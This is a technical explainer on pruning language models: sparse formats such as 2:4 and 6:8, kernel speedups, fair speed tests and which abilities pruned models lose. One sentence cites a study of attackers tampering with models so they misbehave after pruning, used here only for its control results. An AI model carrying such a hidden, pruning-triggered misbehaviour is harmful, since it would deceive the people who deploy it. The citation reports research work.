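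Many deployed models use quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. As the weights shrink, their positions take up a larger share of memory. An 8-bit weight stored with a 16-bit index takes three times its original space, so the format saves memory only when sparsity exceeds two thirds. A 2:4 block takes 20 bits instead of 32 with 8-bit weights, and would take 12 instead of 16 with 4-bit weights and the same position codes. The memory saving from 2:4 thus falls from 44% at 16 bits to 38% at 8 bits and 25% at 4 bits.

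These sums also give the maximum decode speedup. If reading weights took all the decode time, 2:4 sparsity would speed up a 16-bit model by at most 64/36, or 1.78 times, and a 4-bit model by at most 1.33 times.

### Kernels for unstructured sparsity

A kernel can use irregular zeros to reduce memory traffic while still doing every multiplication. It reads the compressed weights from main memory, rebuilds each dense tile in the small, fast memory on the chip, and multiplies the tile as usual. This can speed up decode, but in prefill the rebuilding is extra work.

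The rebuilding has to take less time than the smaller reads save. In a blog post on combining sparsity with quantization, the team behind the PyTorch machine-learning library reports that most kernels for unstructured sparsity, such as Flash-LLM, are faster than dense code only at extreme sparsity, typically 80% or more. At 80%, a format with 16-bit indices reads only 40% as much data as a dense one. If kernels only start to become faster than dense code at that point, unpacking and irregular access must use up a large part of the saving.

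One-shot pruning severely damages models at 70% sparsity, so people who prune without retraining will probably stop near 50%, where these kernels offer little speedup. The kernels are more useful for models that have had long retraining, though even those predict text noticeably worse at 90% sparsity.

A single threshold also leaves out the effect of batch size, the number of requests that the chip processes together. At a batch size of one, a kernel that uses a one-bit mask at 50% sparsity could in theory decode up to 1.78 times as fast as dense code. As the batch grows, each weight is used in more multiplications per read, so the saved reads matter less, until arithmetic becomes the limit and the advantage disappears. The batch size at which this happens varies by chip, so a published threshold is only a rough guide for other chips or batch sizes.

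### Sparse tensor cores

With 2:4 sparsity, the chip can also skip the multiplications by zero. NVIDIA added circuits for this, called sparse tensor cores, with the A100's generation of GPUs. For example, the row (0.8, 0, 0, −0.9) is compressed to 0.8 and −0.9, along with codes for their positions, first and fourth. If the inputs are (1, 2, 1, 1), the sparse tensor core uses these codes to pick the first and fourth inputs and performs two multiplications instead of four. The result is −0.1, the same as in the dense calculation.

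Halving the multiplications doubles the A100's peak rate, from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and from 624 to 1,248 trillion for 8-bit integers. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, so the inputs remain dense. NVIDIA's libraries also require matrix dimensions to be multiples of 16 for 16-bit numbers, or 32 for 8-bit integers.

Real multiplications come close to this doubling only when the matrices are large. Mishra and colleagues measured nearly twice the dense speed on the largest matrices they tried. They note that processing about 40 sequences of 256 tokens together gives a language model 10,000 columns, one of the sizes they plotted. But Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *SlideSparse* that with fewer than 256 tokens at a time, the overhead of NVIDIA's sparse library often exceeded the savings. The doubled arithmetic therefore helps mainly in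 prefill, and any gain in decode has to come from the smaller format.

### How SlideSparse runs 6:8 on 2:4 hardware

Sparse tensor cores support only 50% sparsity, at which many models perform poorly. A milder pattern such as 6:8, in which at most six of every eight consecutive weights are non-zero, removes only a quarter of the weights. The cores can't run it directly, because a group of four may contain three or four non-zero weights and the hardware allows only two. Serving software therefore treats a 6:8 matrix as dense and gains nothing from the zeros.

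SlideSparse, which a team from Microsoft Research and several universities released in March 2026, rewrites each 6:8 block as three 2:4 blocks. It does this with three overlapping windows, each four positions wide and starting two positions after the one before:

```
original weights:                w0   w1   w2   0    w4   w5   0    w7

first window,  positions 0–3:    w0   w1   0    0
second window, positions 2–5:    w2   0    w4   0
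third window,  positions 4–7:    0    w5   0    w7
```

Working from left to right, each window takes the first two non-zero weights that no earlier window has taken. In the example, the first window covers w0, w1 and w2 but can hold only two weights, so it leaves w2 for the second window, which also covers it. This always works, because any weight a window has no room for lies in its last two positions, where the next window overlaps it. Two windows would hold only four weights, so six weights need at least three windows.

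The inputs have to match the new arrangement, so SlideSparse copies them into the same windows:

```
x0 x1 x2 x3   |   x2 x3 x4 x5   |   x4 x5 x6 x7
```

Some inputs now appear twice, but each weight appears only once and is still multiplied by its own input. The sum of the products is therefore unchanged, and the rearrangement reduces accuracy no further than pruning already has.

The block has grown from 8 positions to 12, which is 1.5 times the work. Sparse tensor cores process it at twice the dense rate, so the best possible speedup is 2/1.5, or 1.33 times. Counting multiplications gives the same ratio, since the dense kernel performs eight per block and SlideSparse performs six.

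Shao and colleagues prove a general version for all patterns that allow 2N − 2 non-zero weights in every 2N:

```
number of windows  =  N − 1
expansion          =  4(N − 1) / 2N  =  2 − 2/N
largest speedup    =  2 / (2 − 2/N)  =  N / (N − 1)
```

The speedup limit is 1.5 times for 4:6, where N is 3, and 1.14 times for 14:16, where N is 8. Each limit equals the total number of weights divided by the number that remain, so other hardware could not gain more by skipping zeros.

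SlideSparse copies the inputs while converting them to 8 bits, a step that a quantized model needs anyway. In tests on three data-centre GPUs, the copying made this step take 25% to 53% longer, adding 7 to 32 microseconds. That is at most about 3% of a matrix multiplication that takes a millisecond. The weights need rearranging only once, before deployment, which takes less than 30 seconds for a model with 70 billion weights.

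The 6:8 pattern saves less memory than the 25% that Shao and colleagues give, because their figure leaves out the position codes. With 8-bit weights, six weights and their two-bit codes take 60 bits, compared with 64 for the dense block, a saving of 6%. With 16-bit weights, the saving is 16%. We should therefore expect little from 6:8 when a quantized model decodes for a few users. Shao and colleagues measured decode speedups of 1.07 to 1.21 times, but with 64 to 512 requests running together, where arithmetic also begins to affect speed.

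Prefill shows larger gains. On the A100 with 8-bit integers (INT8), complete models ran 1.29 to 1.34 times as fast with 6:8 as without it. On the RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, the gain was 1.18 to 1.19 times with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). The results for single multiplications vary more from chip to chip. These are the speedups over dense code for square matrices with 16,384 rows:

| Chip and number format | 2:4 | 6:8 with SlideSparse |
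|---|---|---|
| A100, INT8 | 2.18 | 1.46 |
| RTX 4090, FP8 | 2.08 | 1.37 |
| H100, INT8 | 1.79 | 1.33 |
| H100, FP8 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| B200, FP8 | 1.85 | 1.07 |

The A100 exceeds the limit of 1.33 because its sparse tensor cores ran more than twice as fast as the dense code in this test. On the H100 and B200 with FP8, a common choice for serving on recent chips, 6:8 was only 7% or 8% faster than dense code. With matrices of 4,096 rows on the H100, it was 6% slower. The actual layers of a model have different shapes, so these figures don't translate directly into serving speed, but they are a reason to measure on the intended chip.

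PATCH, Mozaffari's mix of dense and 2:4 tiles, also stays below 50% sparsity but needs no extra windows. Its reported speedups reach 1.38 times.

### Why some 2:4 models keep their accuracy

Shao and colleagues justify the milder 6:8 pattern with an accuracy test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Averaged over several reasoning benchmarks, the dense model scored 54.0%, the 6:8 version 51.6% and the 2:4 version 15.3%. They report that they fine-tuned all three with the same settings, so the scores don't show the effect of one-shot pruning alone. But elsewhere in the paper they describe their evaluation as magnitude pruning of already trained models, without training adapted to sparsity. That description may apply only to the models in their speed tests.

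Other 2:4 models have lost much less. The scores below come from different tests, so only the gap within each row is meaningful.

| Model | How the 2:4 version was made | Dense | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (Shao and colleagues) | Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B (Mozaffari) | Standard pruning after training | 54.61% | 48.62% |
| LLaMA-2-7B (PyTorch) | MaskLLM, plus 4-bit quantization | 63.8% | 60.3% |

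MaskLLM uses training rather than a formula to choose which two weights to keep in each group of four. In PyTorch's comparison, the resulting model lost 3.5 points even though it was also quantized to 4 bits. Adding low-rank adapters, small extra matrices that make up for some of the information lost in compression, raised its score to 64.2%, slightly above the dense model's. Mozaffari's SLiM calculates these adapters mathematically, without training.

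The software company Red Hat reported a similar result in December 2024 for Sparse Llama, a 2:4 version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Its engineers fine-tuned the model separately for mathematics, programming and conversation, and said it recovered almost all of its accuracy on a benchmark for each.

Several differences could explain why Qwen3 did so much worse. It is the smallest of these models, and 2:4 generally damages small models more than large ones. The pruning methods also differ, since magnitude pruning ignores the inputs and MaskLLM learns which weights to keep. Training may matter most. Mishra and colleagues introduced 2:4 with a recipe that trains a network, prunes it once and then repeats the entire training run with the zeros held in place. Few owners of a large language model can afford to do that, and a short fine-tuning run is a weak substitute.

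The tests also differ. PyTorch used four multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score about 37.5% on average, so even a badly damaged model could not fall anywhere near 15%. A reasoning problem may require a long chain of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 67% of attempts, but in only 12% if its accuracy per step falls to 90%. No one has varied these factors one at a time across the three models, so the 15.3% is best read as a warning about small models and reasoning tasks, not as the typical result of 2:4 pruning.

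### Support in deployed software

A sparse model also needs serving software that can load it. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models, and LLM Compressor is its companion library for pruning and quantizing them. vLLM's documentation once listed 2:4 models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights as supported on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. However, according to vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, part of the documentation for version 0.10.0 of the library, LLM Compressor no longer supports sparse compression, including 2:4, "due to lack of hardware support and user interest".

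The code changes date from March 2026, when kylesayrs (2026), a developer on the project, proposed removing the complexity of supporting sparse formats. A few days later, in *Remove sparse compression*, the same developer, Sayers (2026), proposed deleting the library's tests for those formats because they had started to fail. The documentation for version 0.10.0 still lists SparseGPT among the supported algorithms. The library could apparently still prune weights, but could no longer save the result in a compressed format.

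All six GPUs that Shao and colleagues tested have sparse tensor cores, so the mention of hardware may refer to missing kernels for particular combinations of chip and number format. PyTorch's post describes such gaps. Sparse Marlin, a kernel for 2:4 models with 4-bit weights, performs well only on GPUs of the A100's generation. NVIDIA's libraries could not combine sparse multiplication with the conversion steps that quantized models need, and their poor documentation of the position codes made the missing kernels slow for others to write. Each new generation of chips requires more of this work, and a project with few users of sparse models has little reason to do it.

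Anyone who has pruned a model to 2:4 should therefore check that the version of the serving software they plan to use can load the format before paying for healing. LLM Compressor had reached version 0.13.0 by July 2026. SlideSparse comes with its own add-on for vLLM, so its users depend on a research team to keep it working as vLLM changes.

### How to run a fair speed test

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow dense baseline can raise it just as a fast sparse kernel can. Shao and colleagues measured INT8 speedups on the B200 for single matrix multiplications with the dimensions of real model layers. With 6:8 sparsity, these ran 4.06 to 4.32 times as fast as dense code, although the theoretical limit is 1.33. They explain that NVIDIA's dense INT8 routine was not yet well optimised for this chip, which inflated every ratio.

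We can use their other measurements to estimate a more realistic gain. The times below are for square matrices with 16,384 rows on the B200. We calculated the sparse times from the published ratios.

| Multiplication | Time | Speedup over dense INT8 | Speedup over dense FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, INT8 | 9.67 ms | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Dense, FP8 | 3.03 ms | 3.19 | 1.00 |
| 6:8, INT8 | 2.53 ms | 3.82 | 1.20 |
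| 2:4, INT8 | 1.58 ms | 6.11 | 1.91 |

INT8 and FP8 both use 8 bits per number, but the dense FP8 routine was more than three times as fast as the dense INT8 one. An engineer choosing a dense model for this chip would use FP8, and against that baseline the speedup from 6:8 falls from 3.82 times to 1.20 times.

Shao and colleagues also ran the limiting case of their pattern, a matrix with no zeros, through the sparse kernel. The expected speedup is 1, since there is nothing to skip. The measured speedup was 2.73 on the B200 with INT8 and 0.91 on the A100. Running an unpruned matrix through the sparse kernel is a simple way to find out how much of a speedup is unrelated to pruning.

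With 4-bit floating-point numbers on the B200, 2:4 sparse code ran at 0.75 times the speed of dense code. But the dense baseline looks suspiciously fast. Its multiplication took 0.68 ms, 4.4 times as fast as dense FP8, whereas halving the bits would normally double the speed at most. We should confirm that timing before concluding that sparsity slows the chip down at 4 bits.

The baseline should also include quantization, because an engineer who wants a faster model can quantize it instead of pruning it. In Mozaffari's comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy by about 1 point, from 54.61% to 53.63%, while 2:4 pruning lowered it by 6 points. The 4-bit weights also take less than half the memory of 16-bit weights in the 2:4 format. Quantization alone is therefore the better choice for decode here. The choice is less clear for prefill, because many kernels convert 4-bit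 weights back to 16 bits before multiplying and so save no arithmetic.

The case for sparsity is stronger when it is combined with quantization. PyTorch compared 4-bit 2:4 models with dense 2-bit models, since both store an eighth of the original bits, not counting the positions of the nonzero weights. The 2:4 model from MaskLLM scored 60.3%, and the two 2-bit models scored 58.6% and 59.8%. But two-bit position codes bring the sparse model to 3 bits per weight, so a 3-bit dense model would have been a closer match, and the comparison doesn't include one. It also measured only accuracy, not speed.

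Red Hat's figures for Sparse Llama show why it matters to separate the effects of sparsity and FP8. On an H100 handling one request at a time, the sparse FP8 model was on average 1.7 times as fast as the dense 16-bit model, but much of that speedup came from FP8. The summary of Red Hat's post attributes an average of 30% lower latency to sparsity alone, while the results section attributes "up to 30% of these gains" to it, which would be a much smaller effect. Red Hat was also testing its own product. For a buyer, the relevant comparison is between sparse FP8 and dense FP8.

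Timing a single multiplication overstates the speedup of the whole model, because the model also spends time on other work. If the weight matrices account for 70% of the running time and become 1.33 times as fast, the whole model is only 1.21 times as fast. In Red Hat's tests, one large multiplication ran up to 2.5 times as fast with FP8 and 2:4 together, but complete requests ran 1.7 times as fast, and the number of requests served per second rose by a factor of 1.5.

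The gap between the speedups in the kernel test and the complete model is widest on the B200. INT8 multiplications ran four times as fast in the kernel test, but the speedup was only 1.05 to 1.21 times when Shao and colleagues ran a complete model with 7 billion weights. A true fourfold gain would shrink that much only if the multiplications took up less than a quarter of the dense model's running time. That seems unlikely in prefill, so the complete dense model may have used a faster routine than the one in the kernel test.

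A useful test therefore times prefill and decode separately, at the batch sizes and context lengths expected in service. If the model will serve a single user, the decode tests should include a batch of one, which the SlideSparse tests don't cover because they start at 64 requests. Timing should run from when a request arrives to the last token of the reply, so that it includes copying inputs, unpacking weights and reading the KV cache.

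The engineer should also measure accuracy on the same pruned model that was timed. Shao and colleagues measured the 1.33-times speedup on Qwen2.5-7B and the 51.6% accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B. They warn users to expect lower accuracy from the sparse models they published for speed tests unless those models are trained further. Their results make it plausible that one 6:8 model could be both fast and accurate, but they didn't report both measurements for any single model.

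## Checking what a pruned model can still do

After pruning a model and measuring its speed, an engineer still has to find out which tasks it can no longer do. The usual first checks are perplexity and a few multiple-choice tests. Both scores can stay nearly the same while the model loses the ability to write working code or solve a maths problem, because neither check requires the model to build on text it has already generated.

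### Why perplexity and multiple choice miss the damage

To measure perplexity, we run held-out text through the model and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )
```

N is the number of tokens. The formula averages over all of them, and most are easy to predict, so much worse predictions on a few tokens barely change the result. The model also predicts each token from the preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions, so one wrong prediction doesn't affect the next.

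Suppose a written solution to a maths problem has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are the digits of intermediate results. Before pruning, the model gives each of these ten a probability of 0.99. After pruning, it gives each one 0.7, and nothing else changes. Its perplexity on the text rises from 8.00 to 8.03. If the model writes the solution itself, picking each token according to its probability, the chance of getting all ten digits right falls from 90% to 3%. An early wrong digit also becomes part of the input for every later step.

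Multiple-choice tests hide damage in another way. On MMLU, the evaluation software often compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. If the probability of the right letter drops from 0.7 to 0.35 and no other letter exceeds it, the answer still counts as correct. A model that no longer knows any of the answers can still score about 25% by guessing.

Small errors matter much more when the output must follow an exact format. An agent typically requests a tool by writing JSON, a text format made of braces, quotation marks and named fields. If the model leaves out one closing brace, the receiving program may reject the whole request, even if its contents are sensible.

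### Losses by method and sparsity

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, studied how an attacker could tamper with a model so that it misbehaves once someone prunes it. As controls, they pruned five untampered models with 7 to 9 billion weights and ran five benchmarks on each. ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest ending of a passage) are multiple-choice tests, like MMLU. HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs them, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems that take several steps. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

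| Pruning | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | HumanEval | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 54.9 | 80.5 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 71.2 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 71.0 | 53.8 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 71.5 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 64.0 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| Wanda, 20% | 71.2 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 51.3 | 34.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 66.3 | 48.6 | 73.6 | 33.5 | 68.5 | 58.1 |
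| Wanda, 50% | 65.0 | 47.9 | 71.2 | 37.8 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 61.8 | 6.7 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 50.9 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 4.9 | 33.9 | 37.6 |

With magnitude pruning at 50%, the model still answers half of the MMLU questions correctly, twice what guessing would give, but it solves no problems in HumanEval or GSM8K. At 20%, the average score falls by only three points, and HumanEval accounts for about two thirds of that loss.

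Pruning harms some generation tasks much more than others. SparseGPT at 50% sparsity keeps 88% of the original MMLU score, counting only points above the 25 that guessing gives. It keeps almost as much of the GSM8K score (86%) but only 49% of the HumanEval score. With the 2:4 pattern, the figures are 66% for MMLU, 49% for GSM8K and 10% for HumanEval. Code suffers most, perhaps because a program has to be exact throughout, whereas a maths solution can contain a clumsy sentence and still be correct. These results make the 2:4 Qwen3 model's fall to 15.3% on the reasoning tasks in the SlideSparse tests less surprising.

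Pruning results for one model are a poor guide to another. Magnitude pruning at 50% lowers Gemma2-9B's average score from 70.3 to 56.6, but Llama-3.1-8B's from 67.3 to 22.5. SparseGPT at 50% lowers Qwen's score by 13 points and Llama's by 21. Small gaps between methods mean little. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gap between 6.7 and 4.9 in the 2:4 rows is three problems.

### What removing layers breaks

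Depth pruning damages a model in larger steps. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and tested six abilities that matter for small agents. They chose the layers that changed the direction of their input vectors least on sample text. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B each lost two of 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost four of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost seven of 28.

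These cuts were chosen so that the pruned models would still have some abilities to measure. Removing four layers from Llama reduced five of the six abilities to the level of guessing. Because the cuts differ in size, we can compare the order in which abilities fail across models, but not the amount of damage.

The table gives retention, the pruned model's score divided by the original model's. It leaves out the sixth ability, which is to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones.

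| Model | Function calling | Maths | Structured output | Following instructions | Knowledge | Knowledge, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

After pruning, every model kept at most 7% of its score on function calling and maths. Much of the loss in function calling came from badly formatted output. Llama wrote parseable calls for only 6% of the prompts, and Qwen for none. A function-calling score of zero therefore doesn't show whether the model can still choose the right function.

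Knowledge seems to hold up well until we allow for guessing. Dhoka and colleagues tested it with MMLU questions and corrected the retention as follows:

```
corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (original score − chance)
```

Llama scored 0.32 before pruning and about 0.25 afterwards. Guessing gives 0.25, so retention corrected for guessing is roughly zero, although the uncorrected ratio of the two scores is 0.76. The refusal test also has a floor, at 0.5, because a model that refuses every prompt handles half of them correctly.

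The correction also weakens the finding that pruning damages abilities in the same order in all four models. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Ranking the abilities by raw retention gives W = 0.92, partly because knowledge and refusal are the two best-retained abilities in every model. After the correction, knowledge is the most damaged ability in Llama, the third most damaged in OLMo, the fifth in Qwen and the least damaged in SmolLM2, and W falls to 0.62. Ranking only the other five abilities by corrected retention gives W = 0.87, so knowledge explains most of the drop.

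Knowledge is also the least reliable of the measurements. Before pruning, Llama and OLMo scored only 0.07 and 0.11 above chance on a test of 300 questions. The order of the middle abilities is therefore uncertain, but function calling and maths clearly collapse in all four models.

### What healing restores

For the healing runs, Dhoka and colleagues had each unpruned model answer about 1,300 prompts per ability, kept up to 1,000 good answers for each ability, and trained its pruned version on them. One million training tokens, divided equally among the abilities and a general pool, restored function calling to between 0.88 and 0.97 of its original score in three models and to 0.54 in Qwen. Maths returned only to between 0.15 and 0.38. The quick recovery of function calling fits the idea that the models had mostly lost a format, which is easier to relearn than arithmetic.

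The choice of which weights to train mattered as much as the choice of data. On Llama, training low-rank adapters in every layer worked about as well as fully training the last three layers. On the other three models, average retention was 0.05 to 0.18 lower with last-layer training than with adapters. The average caps each ability at 1 because healing can raise a score above the original model's, as it did for Llama's structured output (1.49). Trial runs of 300,000 tokens per option identified the better option for all four models.

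The study then tested whether planning the data mixture helps. A planner ran 21 short trial runs, fitted a recovery curve to each ability, and divided the million tokens accordingly. Compared with equal shares, it raised maths retention from 0.38 to about 0.55 on Llama and from 0.21 to as much as 0.35 on OLMo. Only the larger OLMo gain was statistically significant in a test that allowed for variation between training seeds. On Llama, the planner had also switched to training the last three layers, so the mixture may not explain the gain there.

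The trial runs had used 3.48 million tokens of their own. To account for this, Dhoka and colleagues gave the equal-shares method the same total of 4.48 million tokens. These are the retentions for maths, the weakest ability after healing in every model, with the better result where they ran two versions of the planner:

| Model | After pruning | Equal shares, 1M tokens | Planner, 1M plus 3.48M for trials | Equal shares, 4.48M tokens |
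|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The planner loses its advantage when total compute is held equal. Its short trials could not distinguish an ability that recovers slowly from one that has stopped recovering. On SmolLM2, the fitted curve for maths levelled off after a gain of 0.04, so the planner allocated little data to maths, but maths performance kept improving with longer training.

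Longer healing improved SmolLM2's maths but reduced its function calling result from 0.93 to 0.77. The training data also closely resembled the tests (the maths pool came from GSM8K's training problems), so recovery on other maths may be worse. Even in the best maths result in the table, Llama solves about 28% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 47% before pruning.

### Reasoning models that keep going

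A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, often thousands of tokens, so an early error can affect many later steps. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to prune several families of reasoning models, including open Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

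They compared ordinary web text as calibration data with maths problems followed by the model's own reasoning. With web text, the pruning program never measures the inputs that occur while the model is reasoning. For the DeepSeek version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, accuracy on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and the time to run the whole test were:

| Sparsity | Web text | Time | Own reasoning | Time |
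|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 23 min | 93.6% | 23 min |
| 30% | 90.4% | 27 min | 93.4% | 25 min |
| 40% | 89.0% | 38 min | 91.2% | 29 min |
| 50% | 74.4% | 135 min | 90.0% | 35 min |

At 50% sparsity, the pruned model calibrated on web text took almost six times as long as the original because its reasoning was much longer. No sparse-matrix kernel could offset that slowdown. Better calibration removed most of the delay and most of the accuracy loss. Limiting the output also helps. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the model pruned to 40% sparsity and calibrated on its own reasoning scored 89.8% in 10.4 minutes, compared with 90.4% in 10.5 minutes for the unpruned model.

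In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave pruned models 16,384 tokens per problem and counted how often the models ran out of tokens before giving an answer. On MATH-500 problems that the unpruned 7-billion-weight model had solved, raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of unfinished answers from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The 14-billion-weight version behaved similarly.

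At 60% sparsity, 41% of the smaller model's unfinished outputs and 39% of the larger model's already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The models then kept repeating themselves. When Nguyen and colleagues gave them the unpruned model's reasoning up to the point where it had stopped, the pruned models at 60% sparsity still assigned the stop marker a probability of 0.85 or more. At 70% sparsity the probability was below 0.15, so pruning at that level had also damaged the models' ability to identify where to stop.

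The title overstates the case somewhat. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the model with 14 billion weights fell from 88.4% to 67.6% at 60% sparsity, and about 20% of its outputs were unfinished. Counting every unfinished output that contained the right answer as correct raises its accuracy by about 8 points, little more than a third of the loss. Raising the token limit doesn't help much either. On AIME-25, a set of 30 harder competition problems, a limit of 65,536 tokens cut the smaller model's unfinished answers at 50% sparsity from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra answers must have been wrong.

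One remedy, which needs no training, adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values at every token to push it towards finishing. At 60% sparsity, this raised the larger model's average over two maths tests and one coding test from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the unpruned model. Training adapters on reasoning produced by the unpruned 14-billion-weight model improved coding much more, raising the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 37.6% to 51.8%.

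Reasoning seems to survive at low sparsity. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) used unstructured pruning to remove 10% or 20% of the weights from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The pruned models usually matched the originals on four reasoning tests, although magnitude pruning at 20% clearly hurt one of them. Removing one or two whole layers, between 2.7% and 7% of the weights, did much more harm. They also report gains of up to about 10% over the unpruned models at some token limits. But one of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain on it would be three problems, and I would not prune a model in the hope of improving it.

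### Larger models and lost facts

Larger models usually lose less at the same sparsity, but hard problems can still expose severe damage. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to remove half of the 70 billion weights in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, and averaged the scores from three runs. They tested maths (AIME 2024), formal logic (FOLIO) and working out when events could have happened (Temporal Sequences). They also used MuSiQue, which asks questions that combine several facts, and the models had to recall those facts from memory. MuSiQue is scored with F1, which gives partial credit for words that match the reference answer.

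| Model | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, unpruned | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 21.6 |
| Llama 70B, 50% sparse | 23.3 | 71.6 | 97.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama 70B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | 66.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 32B, unpruned | 64.4 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 11.0 |
| Llama 8B, unpruned | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 4.4 |

On AIME, the pruned 70-billion-weight model does worse than an unpruned one with 8 billion weights, but someone who had tested the pruned model only on Temporal Sequences would have found almost nothing wrong.

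The results from Zhang and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that removing weights harms memorised knowledge more than reasoning. The pruned model lost 37% of its score on MuSiQue, which tests knowledge, compared with 10% on FOLIO and 64% on AIME, which test reasoning. It still scores higher on factual recall than either smaller model. Qwen 32B, which has about as many weights as the pruned model has left, does worse on facts but better on everything else. The two models come from different families, so pruning may not explain the whole difference.

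Quantization looks much better than pruning here. The 70-billion-weight model takes about 35 GB when quantized to 4 bits, with no measurable loss of accuracy on AIME. Pruned to 50% sparsity and stored at 16 bits with a one-bit mask, it takes about 79 GB.

Some of the AIME loss may come from the choice of calibration data. When Lucas and colleagues pruned the same 70-billion-weight model to 50%, its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 95.4% to 81.8% if they calibrated on web text, but only to 90.4% if they calibrated on the model's own reasoning. On AIME-25, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights scored 66.7% before pruning, 60% after pruning calibrated on its own reasoning, and 30% after pruning calibrated on web text.

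### Tools and long inputs

Agents need several abilities at once. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared pruned and quantized models on tool use, planning, long inputs and simulated tasks such as science experiments and text games. Planning held up best, with most methods losing less than 5% when the model only had to break a task into steps. Magnitude pruning was the main exception.

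Carrying out the steps was harder. Most compressed models with about 7 billion weights did much worse on the simulated tasks, and Wanda was the only pruning method that kept performance acceptable. Tool use declined more when the model had to answer in JSON than in plain text, consistent with the broken formats in the depth-pruning study. A plan that reads well is therefore weak evidence that a pruned agent can carry it out.

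There is less evidence on how pruned models handle long inputs. Dong and colleagues used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks a model to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text, here up to 40,000 tokens. Pruning and quantization both made retrieval worse, and magnitude pruning worsened it most. On a broader set of long-input tasks, models with at least 7 billion weights lost little performance on code completion or on tasks with examples in the prompt, except under magnitude pruning.

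Retrieval failed beyond about 32,000 tokens in every compressed model, which Dong and colleagues attribute to how developers design and train the models. Because all the compressed models share this limit, we can learn little about pruning from it. The calibration passages were only 512 tokens long, so the scores used to choose which weights to remove didn't reflect long-range retrieval. Calibrating on longer text might protect it better, but Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

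### A test set for a pruned model

These results suggest testing a pruned model mainly on what it writes, with perplexity as a quick alarm for gross damage. A reasonable minimum is:

| Task | What to record |
|---|---|
| Programs, run against tests | Share that pass |
| Maths problems of two difficulties | Correct answers, unfinished answers and tokens used |
| Function calls in the format the application uses | Share that parse, then share with the right function and arguments |
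| Questions of fact, without documents | Correct answers, with chance subtracted if there are options |
| Retrieval from inputs as long as those in service | Correct answers at each length |
| Complete tasks from the intended application | Success, steps taken and time |

By recording parsing failures separately from wrong answers, an engineer can tell whether healing needs to restore a format or an ability. Recording unfinished answers separately also helps identify a model that reasons well but doesn't stop. The calibration and healing data should not include any test items, and at least one test task should differ from the healing data.

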